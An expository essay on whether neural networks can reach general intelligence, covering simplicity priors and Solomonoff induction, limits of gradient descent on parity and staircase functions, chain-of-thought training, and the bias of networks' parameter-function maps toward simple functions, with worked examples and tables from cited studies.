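Goldblum and colleagues describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and accept that nobody can prove such facts about all real data. They also point out that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, does a limited amount of computation for each input. Many short programs need more steps than that, so a transformer cannot run them directly.

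### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the letter C stands for the cubic from the earlier example, while the straight line takes a page of code. In that language the cubic is the simpler guess. Any preference is a preference for simplicity in some language. A person who gives the cubic a probability of 1/2 and the line 1/1,024 can use a code in which the cubic takes 1 bit and the line takes 10. Sterkenburg concludes that advice to prefer simple hypotheses is empty until someone says which descriptions count.

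The usual reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A program written in one general-purpose language will run in another with the help of a translator, so the two measures of complexity can differ by at most the length of a translator between them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language. But the long run may be very long, because a difference of 5,000 bits hardly matters for a sequence of a billion bits but can completely determine the predictions of someone who has seen only that 4, 8 and 11 map to themselves. General intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks after a few examples, which is when the choice of language matters most.

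Ebtekar and colleagues accept this criticism and also ask Goldblum and colleagues what the data are simple relative to. They propose asking how *accessible* a piece of information is to a particular learner, instead of looking for an absolute measure. In their example, one can pass on the text of *Hamlet* by sending the whole play or a shorter, compressed file. If the recipient has an internet connection, a one-line command to download it is enough. If they know the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. The message can be shorter when the recipient already has more of what they need, even though the play itself is no simpler.

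They write q for everything the learner can already look up, which might include the whole of the World Wide Web. M^q is Solomonoff induction with access to q, so a program is now short if it can fetch most of what it needs. A language that makes the learner's existing knowledge easy to use is then no longer an arbitrary choice. Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor that has code p, on any data x:

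L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c

L is the total log loss, μ_p is the rival, and c is a constant that depends only on the reference computer. MI^q(p : x) is the information about the data that the rival's code p contains beyond what is in q. Ebtekar and colleagues define it as the number of bits by which access to p would reduce the loss of M^q. If M^q has a loss of 1,000 bits on the data and would have a loss of only 400 with access to p, then MI is 600, and the rival's loss can be lower than that of M^q by at most 600 bits plus c.

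A rival can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code already contains part of the answer, like a program for predicting football scores that has next season's results typed into it. A further theorem shows that nobody can produce such a program from q. On average, a procedure of r bits can add at most about r bits of information about the answer, even if it uses random numbers.

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that M^q will predict accurately. They claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. If tomorrow's events were unrelated to anything in q, every accessible method would fail. The theorem also does not account for running time, and they remark that with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer.

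This makes it hard to use the theorem as evidence about actual networks. Ebtekar and colleagues see signs that the leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg objects that, with a suitable choice of language and limits on computation, *any* computable method counts as an approximation to it. He recommends studying a network's particular preference and finding out which data it suits. By that standard, Goldblum and colleagues' tables are more informative than the general theory, because they show one kind of network succeeding on data it was not designed for.

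They also count against premise 1 of the objection, which says that neither the task nor the network favours functions that generalise. Ebtekar and colleagues' argument about series of problems still implies that relying on this evidence has no ultimate justification, but the same argument would equally undermine every other empirical claim, including any that an objector might make about networks.

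### Is any intelligence general?

If learners succeed because their preferences suit certain problems, "general" may be the wrong word for them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, argue that the word is wrong even for people. They say evolution made humans good at what mattered for survival and left them unable to see what they are bad at. They consider Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history, good at chess only by human standards, because a program that plays far better is not especially hard to write.

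In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk publicly disagreed with LeCun. They said he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

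That fraction is tiny, but nearly all the functions outside it are as random as coin tosses, so no learner could generalise on them. Chess is a better example of how human generality is limited even among structured problems, because it has short rules and plenty of structure, yet people are still fairly bad at it. But human generality still covers medicine, plumbing and mathematics, and a machine with the same range would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

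Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a generalist is a bad use of resources. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem and add that a finite supply of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves nothing for each. This would be a good argument if the tasks were all equally important and had nothing in common. Legg and Hutter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject as unachievable, gives environments unequal weights. Because the weights have a finite sum, a finite number of environments carries nearly all the weight. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with another when the two share structure, but they warn that tasks can also interfere with each other, and they doubt that one system could be the best at both protein folding and laundry.

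In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues blended the outputs of two image networks, the small GoogLeNet and the larger ViT, with a penalty for relying on the larger one. The figures are the percentages of pictures classified correctly in two small collections (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and in the much larger ImageNet.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
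| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Blend | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The blend matched the better network on two collections and fell about three points short on the other. Goldfeder and colleagues say that apparently general models do best when they specialise internally, so they could object that the blend contains two specialists. But a system that contains the right specialists and uses each where it works is general for its user's purposes.

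They instead propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This goal covers a broader range of tasks than general intelligence usually does, although it permits separate training for each task. They do not object to fixed objectives as such. They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, as a way to acquire knowledge that can be used across many tasks.

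The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, in a letter that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker objected to the idea of an all-purpose power to solve problems, not to the finding that people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others. If intelligence means anything, he suggested, it is "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson disagreed about the related idea of superintelligence. He could not define it strictly, but said an AI could do things that would convince him it was superintelligent.

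Pinker's definition of intelligence leaves room for an ability that serves many goals, though he is right that no system could be good at everything. He explains "using information" as computing with logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. These are much the same whether someone is driving a car or looking after a baby. He notes that a basketball strategy can be clever under professional rules and stupid under college rules, but a player who can read the rulebook and think through the consequences can play well under either.

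## When gradients point towards a solution and when they do not

A preference for simple functions helps a learner only if it can find them. According to premise 2 of the objection, training a network is like opening the silent lock, with no sign of progress until the search has nearly succeeded. Some problems do behave this way. Researchers have worked out why and found changes that make several of them easy.

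### Twenty switches

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, imagined an organism with 20 possible connections in its brain, each present or absent. Only one of the 1,048,576 arrangements helps the organism to reproduce. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so natural selection cannot favour partial progress and can find the good arrangement only by chance.

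They then let learning settle some of the connections. Each of an organism's 20 genes was correct, wrong or undecided. During its life, the organism tried random settings for its undecided connections and stopped if it found the good arrangement. *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993) reports that there were 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 tries, and that they began with about half their genes undecided, a quarter correct and a quarter wrong. Fitness ranged from 20 for an organism born with the good arrangement to 1 for one that never found it. The table gives the average fitness that Harvey calculated for organisms with no wrong genes.

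| Undecided genes | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 0 | 20.00 |

Fitness now rises well before the genes are all correct, so selection has a slope to follow. An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed, and only about 3 of the first 1,000 organisms had no wrong genes. In Harvey's version of the program, successful organisms typically appeared between generations 5 and 15, and their descendants soon took over. Houghton (2024) says in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the wrong genes disappeared at about generation 20. Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's program never solved the problem.

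Twenty generations contain 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the number of arrangements. But at up to 1,000 tries each, they could make 20 million tries, more than it would take to check every arrangement. The saving is in organisms, and Hinton and Nowlan justify it by pointing out that a try takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism. The tries were random, and nothing an organism learned passed into its genes. The slope appeared because learning gave organisms that were partly right a better chance of reproducing.

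Learning is only one way to create such a slope. Houghton replaced it with cooperation: a group of four succeeded if, for each gene, at least one member had the correct version. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to 16 out of 20. Cooperation had made partial solutions useful, although the good arrangement was no easier to describe.

### Parity and the missing signal

Unlike the fitness of these organisms without learning, a neural network's loss is rarely flat, but its slope may have nothing to do with the task. For example, the slope may only lead the network to make less extreme predictions, which would reduce the loss for many different targets. The gradient signal is the part of the gradient that depends on which target function is the true one, and only this part can guide the search.

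Parity is the standard example of a target with almost no gradient signal. The target is whether the number of ones in certain positions of a bit string is odd. If the positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer for 10110 is odd, because all three contain a one. Flipping any one of these three bits changes the answer, which doesn't depend on the other bits. The learner is trained on random strings and their answers, but isn't given the positions.

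With two bits there are four possible parities. In the table, +1 means even and −1 means odd.

| String | No positions | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two columns agree on two strings and disagree on two, so multiplying them row by row and averaging gives zero. Mathematicians call such functions orthogonal. The same holds for strings of any length, because multiplying two parities cancels the positions they share and leaves a parity of the positions that only one of them uses, which is even for half of all strings. A learner that predicts from 14 of the 15 relevant positions is therefore right half the time, the same as a learner that has found none.

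In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah used this property to calculate how small the gradient signal is. Let h(x) be the correct answer for a string x, p(x) the network's output, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes as one parameter increases. The loss is half the squared error.

1. Averaged over all strings, the slope of the loss for this parameter is the average of (p(x) − h(x)) · g(x).
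2. This equals the average of p(x) · g(x) minus the average of h(x) · g(x). Only the second average depends on the target, so it is the signal.
3. The 2^d parities of d bits behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the signals for all 2^d possible targets add up to no more than the average of g(x)².
4. The mean squared signal over the possible targets is therefore at most the average of g(x)² divided by 2^d.
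5. Adding this up over all the parameters gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / 2^d

G² is an upper bound on the average, over all strings x, of the sum of g(x)² across all parameters. When d is 30, the typical signal is at most G/√(2³⁰), or about 3 × 10⁻⁵ G. This limit on the signal applies to every network design, at any given setting of the parameters.

Engineers estimate the average over all strings from a batch of examples, and the random error of an estimate from B examples is roughly G/√B. With 1,000 examples, the error is about 3 per cent of G, or a thousand times the signal. Reducing it to the size of the signal would take about a billion examples, as many as there are 30-bit strings. Rounding sets a further limit, because a standard 32-bit number is accurate to about one part in 17 million, and for 48-bit strings the signal is no larger than that.

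Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network ten neurons for every input bit. It learned parities of short strings, but at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. The network was large enough to compute any of the parities, for example by counting the ones in the chosen positions and feeding the count into a zigzag function that is high at odd numbers and low at even ones.

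The failure is also not due to complexity or a lack of data. Thirty bits are enough to describe which positions count. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that if all the answers are correct, solving a system of linear equations reveals the parity efficiently, and a few dozen examples normally contain enough information. So a textbook method finds some simple targets that standard gradient descent does not. If a small share of the answers are wrong, solving the equations no longer works, and the best known method takes time that grows almost exponentially with the number of bits.

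Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, accept the bound but warn that it doesn't prove gradient descent can never learn parities. The gradient for a single example is (p(x) − h(x)) · g(x), from which one can normally recover the answer h(x), and enough answers determine the parity. Averaging over many examples removes this information. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, add that gradient descent with small batches could imitate any efficient learning algorithm, given a network specially wired to do so. Engineers don't train such networks, so this matters more for what one can prove than for what happens in practice.

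### Sparse parities and hidden progress

The signal can be much larger when there are fewer possible targets. If exactly 3 of 30 positions count, there are 4,060 possible parities, and the same bound allows a signal of about G/64, some 500 times stronger than for an arbitrary parity of 30 bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on sparse parities, with 2, 3 or 4 relevant positions among 10, 20 or 30. For every combination they tried in the main experiments, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate (the size of the steps).

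In most of these runs the network seemed to learn nothing for a long time, and then its error fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the objection's explanation that the network was searching at random until it happened to find a solution. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, but in a million runs none succeeded near the start. The time to success depended mainly on the network's initial parameters and much less on which examples it received. Beyond a certain size, larger networks were no faster, whereas a random search would benefit from trying more possibilities at once.

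They explain the success with a single neuron. Each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, so a parity is the product of the chosen bits. The neuron adds up all the bits with weights of 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss falls as the output agrees more with the answer. If there are five bits and the answer is the product of the first two, the slope of the loss, averaged over all 32 strings, is −3/16 for the weights on the first two bits and +1/16 for the other three. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the rest, even though a single neuron of this kind cannot compute the parity.

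The slopes differ because multiplying the answer by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a single bit, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit leaves a product of three bits. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, which correlates more strongly with a single bit than with a product of three. With 31 bits and a parity of four, the slopes shrink to magnitudes of about 0.0025 for the relevant weights and 0.0003 for the others. The relevant weights still have larger slopes, but it would take about 80,000 examples to reduce the random error to the size of those slopes.

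Barak and colleagues also analysed a network that multiplies several sums together, with one relevant bit in each sum. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three relevant bits and equal weights w, the rate is w², so each doubling of a weight takes half as long as the one before. The many irrelevant weights outweigh the relevant ones until late in training, so for large inputs the error rate stays at 49 per cent or higher for nearly all of the training time, even though the relevant weights grow throughout. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while the loss stayed flat.

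A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a search lacks direction. But progress is still slow, and it becomes hopeless as the number of relevant bits grows. The number of steps rises roughly as a power of the input length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits, and a known lower bound implies that noisy gradient descent can't do much better on any network. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten relevant bits from 1,000. In the experiments, the exponent was also larger for longer inputs.

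All these calculations assume that ones and zeros are equally common and that the bits are independent. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs are less uniform. Suppose each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, and ten of the 30 positions count. The answer is then even 57 per cent of the time when a relevant bit is 0, and 43 per cent of the time when it is 1. Each relevant bit now gives some indication of the answer on its own, while irrelevant bits make no difference.

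### Targets with a staircase

Adding easier parts to a target can also make its hardest part learnable. Abbe and colleagues studied what they call staircase functions. If each bit is +1 or −1, the function is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + …

Each term in a staircase function is a parity with one more bit than the term before. The same five-layer network was trained on two targets over strings of 30 bits. One was the product of ten bits, and the other was a ten-step staircase that ended in that product. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the product alone.

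There are about 30 million ways to choose ten bits from 30. On the staircase, the network can find x₁ first because x₁ correlates with the answer on its own. The network then only needs to find which bit to multiply x₁ by. Finding all ten bits this way, one at a time, means considering at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 possibilities. Abbe and colleagues measured how strongly the network's output matched each term during training, and the terms appeared in order.

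The two targets give the learner different information. A parity has two possible answers, whereas the staircase adds up ten terms, and each term the network gets right lowers the loss by itself. So the staircase rewards partial solutions, as learning did for Hinton and Nowlan's organisms. Abbe and colleagues proved that networks can learn such functions in polynomial time, but the proof covers an unusual method that trains one neuron at a time, starting from the first layer. Their experiments used an ordinary network and ordinary gradient descent.

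They also conjecture that ordinary networks would fail if enough of the lowest steps were missing. If the longest term contained every bit, a different kind of algorithm could still succeed by starting from that term and working downwards. Here too, gradient descent may need the lowest steps when other methods do not.

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) relaxes the requirement that each term extend a single earlier one. In a merged staircase, a new term can combine bits from any earlier terms if it introduces at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies because only x₄ is new in the last term. When the number of relevant bits is fixed, this condition is necessary and almost sufficient for a two-layer network to learn from a number of examples proportional to the input length.

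Larger leaps require more examples. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of three, because its second term introduces three new bits at once. *The merged-staircase property* conjectures that for leaps of more than two, the number of examples grows roughly as d^(l/2), where d is the number of input bits and l is the largest leap. Ignoring constant factors, when d is 1,000, this is about 32,000 examples for a leap of three and 10¹⁵ for a leap of ten. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to deeper networks, using targets whose terms are products of a few earlier terms. For example, a parity of eight bits can build on two parities of four bits, each of which builds on two parities of two bits.

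### Showing the steps

Engineers can also train a network on intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with rows of small pictures. Each picture contained a line that sloped up or down, and the network had to determine whether the number of downward slopes in the row was odd. When the loss depended only on the final answer, the network succeeded with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When an additional loss measured its error on each picture's slope, it learned quickly, and 2,500 steps were enough for longer rows too. Recognising a slope and calculating the parity of three bits were both easy, but the network couldn't learn them together from the final answer alone.

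Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that training on intermediate results can make an otherwise unlearnable parity learnable. The parity depends on half of the input bits, and the network isn't told which. The training data includes the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then of each group of four, and so on up to the final answer. With 64 input bits, 32 are relevant and there are 31 results to learn. The first 16 are each the parity of one of 2,016 possible pairs of bits. Without the intermediate results, the network has to find the 32 relevant bits among about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets.

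During training, the network receives the correct results of earlier steps as it produces the next one. Afterwards it must use its own results, so an error in one step can cause errors in later ones. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of the 31 steps has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the final error rate is at most 3.1 per cent. They also extend the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some of these functions cannot be learned from inputs and final answers alone.

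Kim and Suzuki (2024) also proved a version of this result for transformers, in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. "Chain of thought" means that the network writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* uses parities with some wrong answers. No efficient method is known for learning these from final answers alone, but the paper finds that the written steps make learning tractable. Wies and colleagues also cite an experiment in which writing out the intermediate calculations raised language models' accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

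But someone has to know the steps already. In the theorem about polynomial-time functions, the training data contain the intermediate results of a procedure that solves the problem. Training on such data passes on a known method, and Lehman and Stanley's complaint about designing a series of easier tasks applies here too.

A network may sometimes need training on fewer steps because it can reuse a skill. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) considers a transformer trained to tell whether a string of a's and b's switches from one letter to the other an even number of times. This is easier than telling whether the number of b's is even. Applying the trained network repeatedly to its own results solves the harder task with no further training, although a person had to devise this method.

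### When only the final answer earns a reward

Engineers now often train language models by rewarding correct final answers and leaving the models to find the steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies a task where this fails. The network has to produce a chain of answers, each a parity of two or three bits, and it earns a reward only if the chain is valid. If it guesses 30 answers at random, it gets them all right about once in a billion attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. The remedy is to reveal part of a correct solution and let the network complete it, which again requires worked solutions. When only the last answer is missing, even a random guess earns a reward half the time. Revealing an earlier result also reduces a parity of three bits to a parity of two, which is easier to learn.

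Rewards for final answers can work without such help if each correct step makes a reward more likely. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) calculates how quickly a network then learns. The network gives every possible next step a score, from which it calculates the step's probability. Suppose each update raises the correct step's score by at least β more than that of any alternative. The odds against the correct step then fall by a factor of at least e^β per update. If β is 0.1 and the odds start at 99 to 1 against, they become even within about 46 updates. If an update raises a wrong step's score more, β is negative and the odds can get worse.

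For a parity, this advantage depends on how reliably the network performs the remaining steps. Suppose it keeps a running parity as it reads the string, so that each mistake reverses the final answer, and ten steps remain. If the network gets each remaining step right 60 per cent of the time, getting the current step right rather than wrong raises its chance of a reward by only one in ten million. If its accuracy is 99 per cent, the increase is 82 percentage points. The reward can therefore refine a chain of reasoning that mostly works, but it gives almost no direction to a network that can barely perform the steps.

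Imitation can provide the initial competence. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) considers training data that mix long solutions to a parity problem, which include the steps, with short ones that give only the answer. It proves that, for a simple type of network, learning to predict this text is not enough to solve the task, but reinforcement learning afterwards succeeds.

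As a simplified example, suppose that after imitation the network writes out the steps in one answer out of ten and always gets these right, but guesses in the other nine and is right half the time. If engineers keep only the correct answers and train the network to imitate them, the odds of a long answer double in each round. After five rounds the odds have risen from 1:9 to 32:9, so 78 per cent of the answers include the steps. The reward made the network more likely to use steps it had already learned from a minority of its examples.

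### How far real tasks meet the condition

Gradient descent can reach a complicated target if the target breaks into small parts and the network gets separate evidence about each. The evidence may be a fall in the loss when the network gets a part right, as with a staircase, or an example that shows the intermediate result. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim about training, but it is true of some simple targets, including some that a small network could compute.

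People can't spot hidden parities just by looking at examples, and the same is true of cryptographic hash functions, so a machine could fail at these tasks and still have general intelligence. An important ability would count against gradient descent if it had no useful parts and nobody could demonstrate it.

Nobody knows how many real tasks contain a parity-like search. Barak and colleagues leave open whether understanding language or writing programs does, and how far their findings extend to real problems. The theorems also concern small or simplified networks, mostly with random bits as input. It is not obvious how to measure the largest leap in learning to write a proof or run a business. *The merged-staircase property* suggests that even for functions of bits, deeper networks will need a different measure of difficulty.

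It is also hard to tell from the data or the task alone whether gradients will point towards a solution. Abbe and Sandon report that Ohad Shamir found evidence that neither well-behaved inputs nor well-behaved targets are enough by themselves to guarantee that gradient methods will work. A sudden improvement during training doesn't show whether gradients were pointing towards a solution beforehand, since it can follow a long period of hidden progress.

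Hinton and Nowlan thought evolution's success was a good reason to believe that its search space has slopes, but they noted that this doesn't show the slopes would exist without learning. Similarly, a network's success at a task shows that training received enough direction for that task. It doesn't show how much of that direction came from steps people had already worked out and written down, or whether training will get any direction where people haven't done this.

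## Whether neural networks are a space of random functions

Gradient descent can bring a network's loss to zero and still leave the network useless on new inputs. Premise 1 of the objection is that the few functions that generalise are scattered among the many that only fit the examples, and that nothing in the network favours them. This would be correct if training were equally likely to produce each of these functions. But training sets parameters, and many settings of the parameters can give the same function, so some functions can be more likely than others.

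### Counting by hand

The parameter-function map links each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. One can work out the whole map for a single artificial neuron. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Let w₁ and w₂ each be −1, 0 or 1, and let b be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. That gives 36 parameter settings, and there are 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits.

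| Function | Settings that give it |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 12 |
| Always no | 12 |
| Each of 12 others, such as "x₁ and x₂" or "not x₁" | 1 |
| "x₁ and x₂ differ" | 0 |
| "x₁ and x₂ are the same" | 0 |

The two constant functions are so common because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. When b is 1.5, the total falls below zero only if both weights are −1 and both inputs are 1, so eight of the nine pairs of weights give "always yes".

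Suppose someone draws settings at random until one outputs yes for both 00 and 01. Fifteen settings do, and 13 of these also output yes for 10. This learner therefore has an 87 per cent chance of predicting yes for 10, while a learner that drew functions with equal probability would have a 50 per cent chance. The preference helps if the true function is "always yes", but usually gives the wrong answer if it is "not x₁".

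The two functions that no settings produce are parities, which a single neuron can't compute. Larger networks can compute them, so we need an experiment to find out whether the settings of larger networks are spread as unevenly across functions.

### Ten billion random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^128 possible functions from those inputs to that output, about 3.4 × 10^38, and they checked that the network could express almost all of them. They then set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all the functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been about 1 in 7 × 10^18.

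The same functions kept coming up. The counts closely matched a rule that gives the r-th most common function a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function accounts for about 1 per cent of draws and the hundredth most common for about 1 in 9,000. If the rule holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are only enough to test it for the most common functions.

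The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a list of 128 answers and measured how well a standard method compressed the list. All the high-probability functions compressed well. Other measures of simplicity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

A theorem from the study of description length suggests why. It says that the probability of a function f is at most

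2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of the length of f's shortest description, and a and b depend on the network. Roughly speaking, anyone who knows the network's design can rank its functions by probability and identify a common one by its rank, which takes only a few bits. A function that comes up often therefore has a short description, provided the design itself is easy to describe. The theorem shows that if a network favours some functions over others, the favoured ones will be simple, but it doesn't prove that any network has such a preference.

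### Memorising random labels

Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them cannot be why networks generalise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training image classifiers on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, then again after replacing every label with a random one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks trained without any of the usual measures against memorising.

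| Network | Parameters | Training images, random labels | New images, true labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 76.07 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 10.48 |

Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the networks did no better than guessing on new images, getting about one in ten right. Yet they memorised the training labels almost perfectly, with the same settings as before and only a few times as many training steps. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network memorised 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

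The usual measures against memorising don't explain the difference either. Training on slightly altered copies of the pictures and penalising large parameters together raised Inception's score with true labels only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. The penalty stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but Inception and the plain network still fitted them.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could in effect reach only a small set of simple functions, the network would have failed to fit the random labels. Networks can therefore reach an enormous range of functions and still generalise when the labels are real. Simplicity can still explain why they generalise, but only as a bias that the data can override.

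Valle Pérez and colleagues found signs of such a preference in image networks. They estimated the probability that random parameters would fit a given set of labels, and it fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. This probability, P, also limits the error on new cases. For networks drawn at random from those that fit all m training examples, the average error satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

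−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no examples and δ = 0.01. If every labelling were equally likely, P would be 1/2^10,000 and the formula's limit on the error would be 50 per cent, the same as guessing. If P is 10^(−434), the limit drops below 10 per cent. So random networks that fit the data can be extremely rare and still generalise well, as long as they are much more common than they would be if every labelling were equally likely.

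For handwritten digits sorted into two classes, the upper limit on a convolutional network's error was 13.4 per cent, and a trained network's actual error was 2.3 per cent. For small photographs, the limit was 48.5 per cent and the actual error was 32.0 per cent. That limit was hardly informative, since guessing between two classes gives an error of about 50 per cent. Applying the limit to trained networks also assumes that training picks roughly at random among the parameters that fit the data.

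### Weakening the preference on purpose

These results don't prove that the preference for simple functions causes generalisation, since some other property of networks might produce both. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used ten-layer networks whose neurons apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, because larger initial weights weaken the preference in these networks. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64.

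The networks with small initial weights did well on simple targets, while those with initial weights eight times as large did much worse. Both did badly on very complicated targets. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the examples did no better than chance on any target. Networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits also generalised worse when they started with larger weights.

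Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each function, the two effects cancel, and random parameters produce simple and complicated functions about equally often. If the probability halves only every two bits, a random network computes a function with a complexity of 100 bits about a trillion times as often as one with 20 bits, because the 100-bit functions are 2^80 times as numerous and each is only 2^40 times less likely. In the networks with small weights, the two effects nearly cancelled, while those with large weights mostly produced complicated functions.

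In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the target function, the random learner's error rose steadily. The error of the network with a strong preference for simple functions hardly changed, because it seldom learned complicated functions even when they were allowed. The preference had the effect that classical statistics attributes to a limit on what the network can represent.

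### Networks found by guessing

In principle, one can train a network without gradients by redrawing all its parameters at random until it fits the examples. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that a network found by this "guess and check" method usually generalises if some much narrower network (with fewer neurons in each layer) could have produced the labels.

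1. Let p be the probability that random parameters give exactly the target function. A fitting network then turns up within about 1/p guesses on average.
2. The method therefore chooses from about 1/p functions, all drawn without regard to the examples.
3. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs gets N random examples right with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN).
4. If N is well above ln(1/p)/ε, probably none of the 1/p functions that are wrong this often will fit all the examples by luck.

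The precise result is that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

We still need to show that p is not too small. Suppose that each parameter has 16 possible values, including zero, and that a network with ten inputs and three hidden neurons produced the labels. A network with 100 hidden neurons can copy it by giving three neurons the right weights and setting the outgoing weights of the other 97 to zero. The incoming weights of those 97 can then take any values. So only 130 of the wide network's 1,100 parameters need particular values, and p is at least 1/16^130. About 3,800 examples are then enough for an error below 10 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The standard calculation, which counts each setting of the 1,100 parameters as a separate possibility, would require about 30,500.

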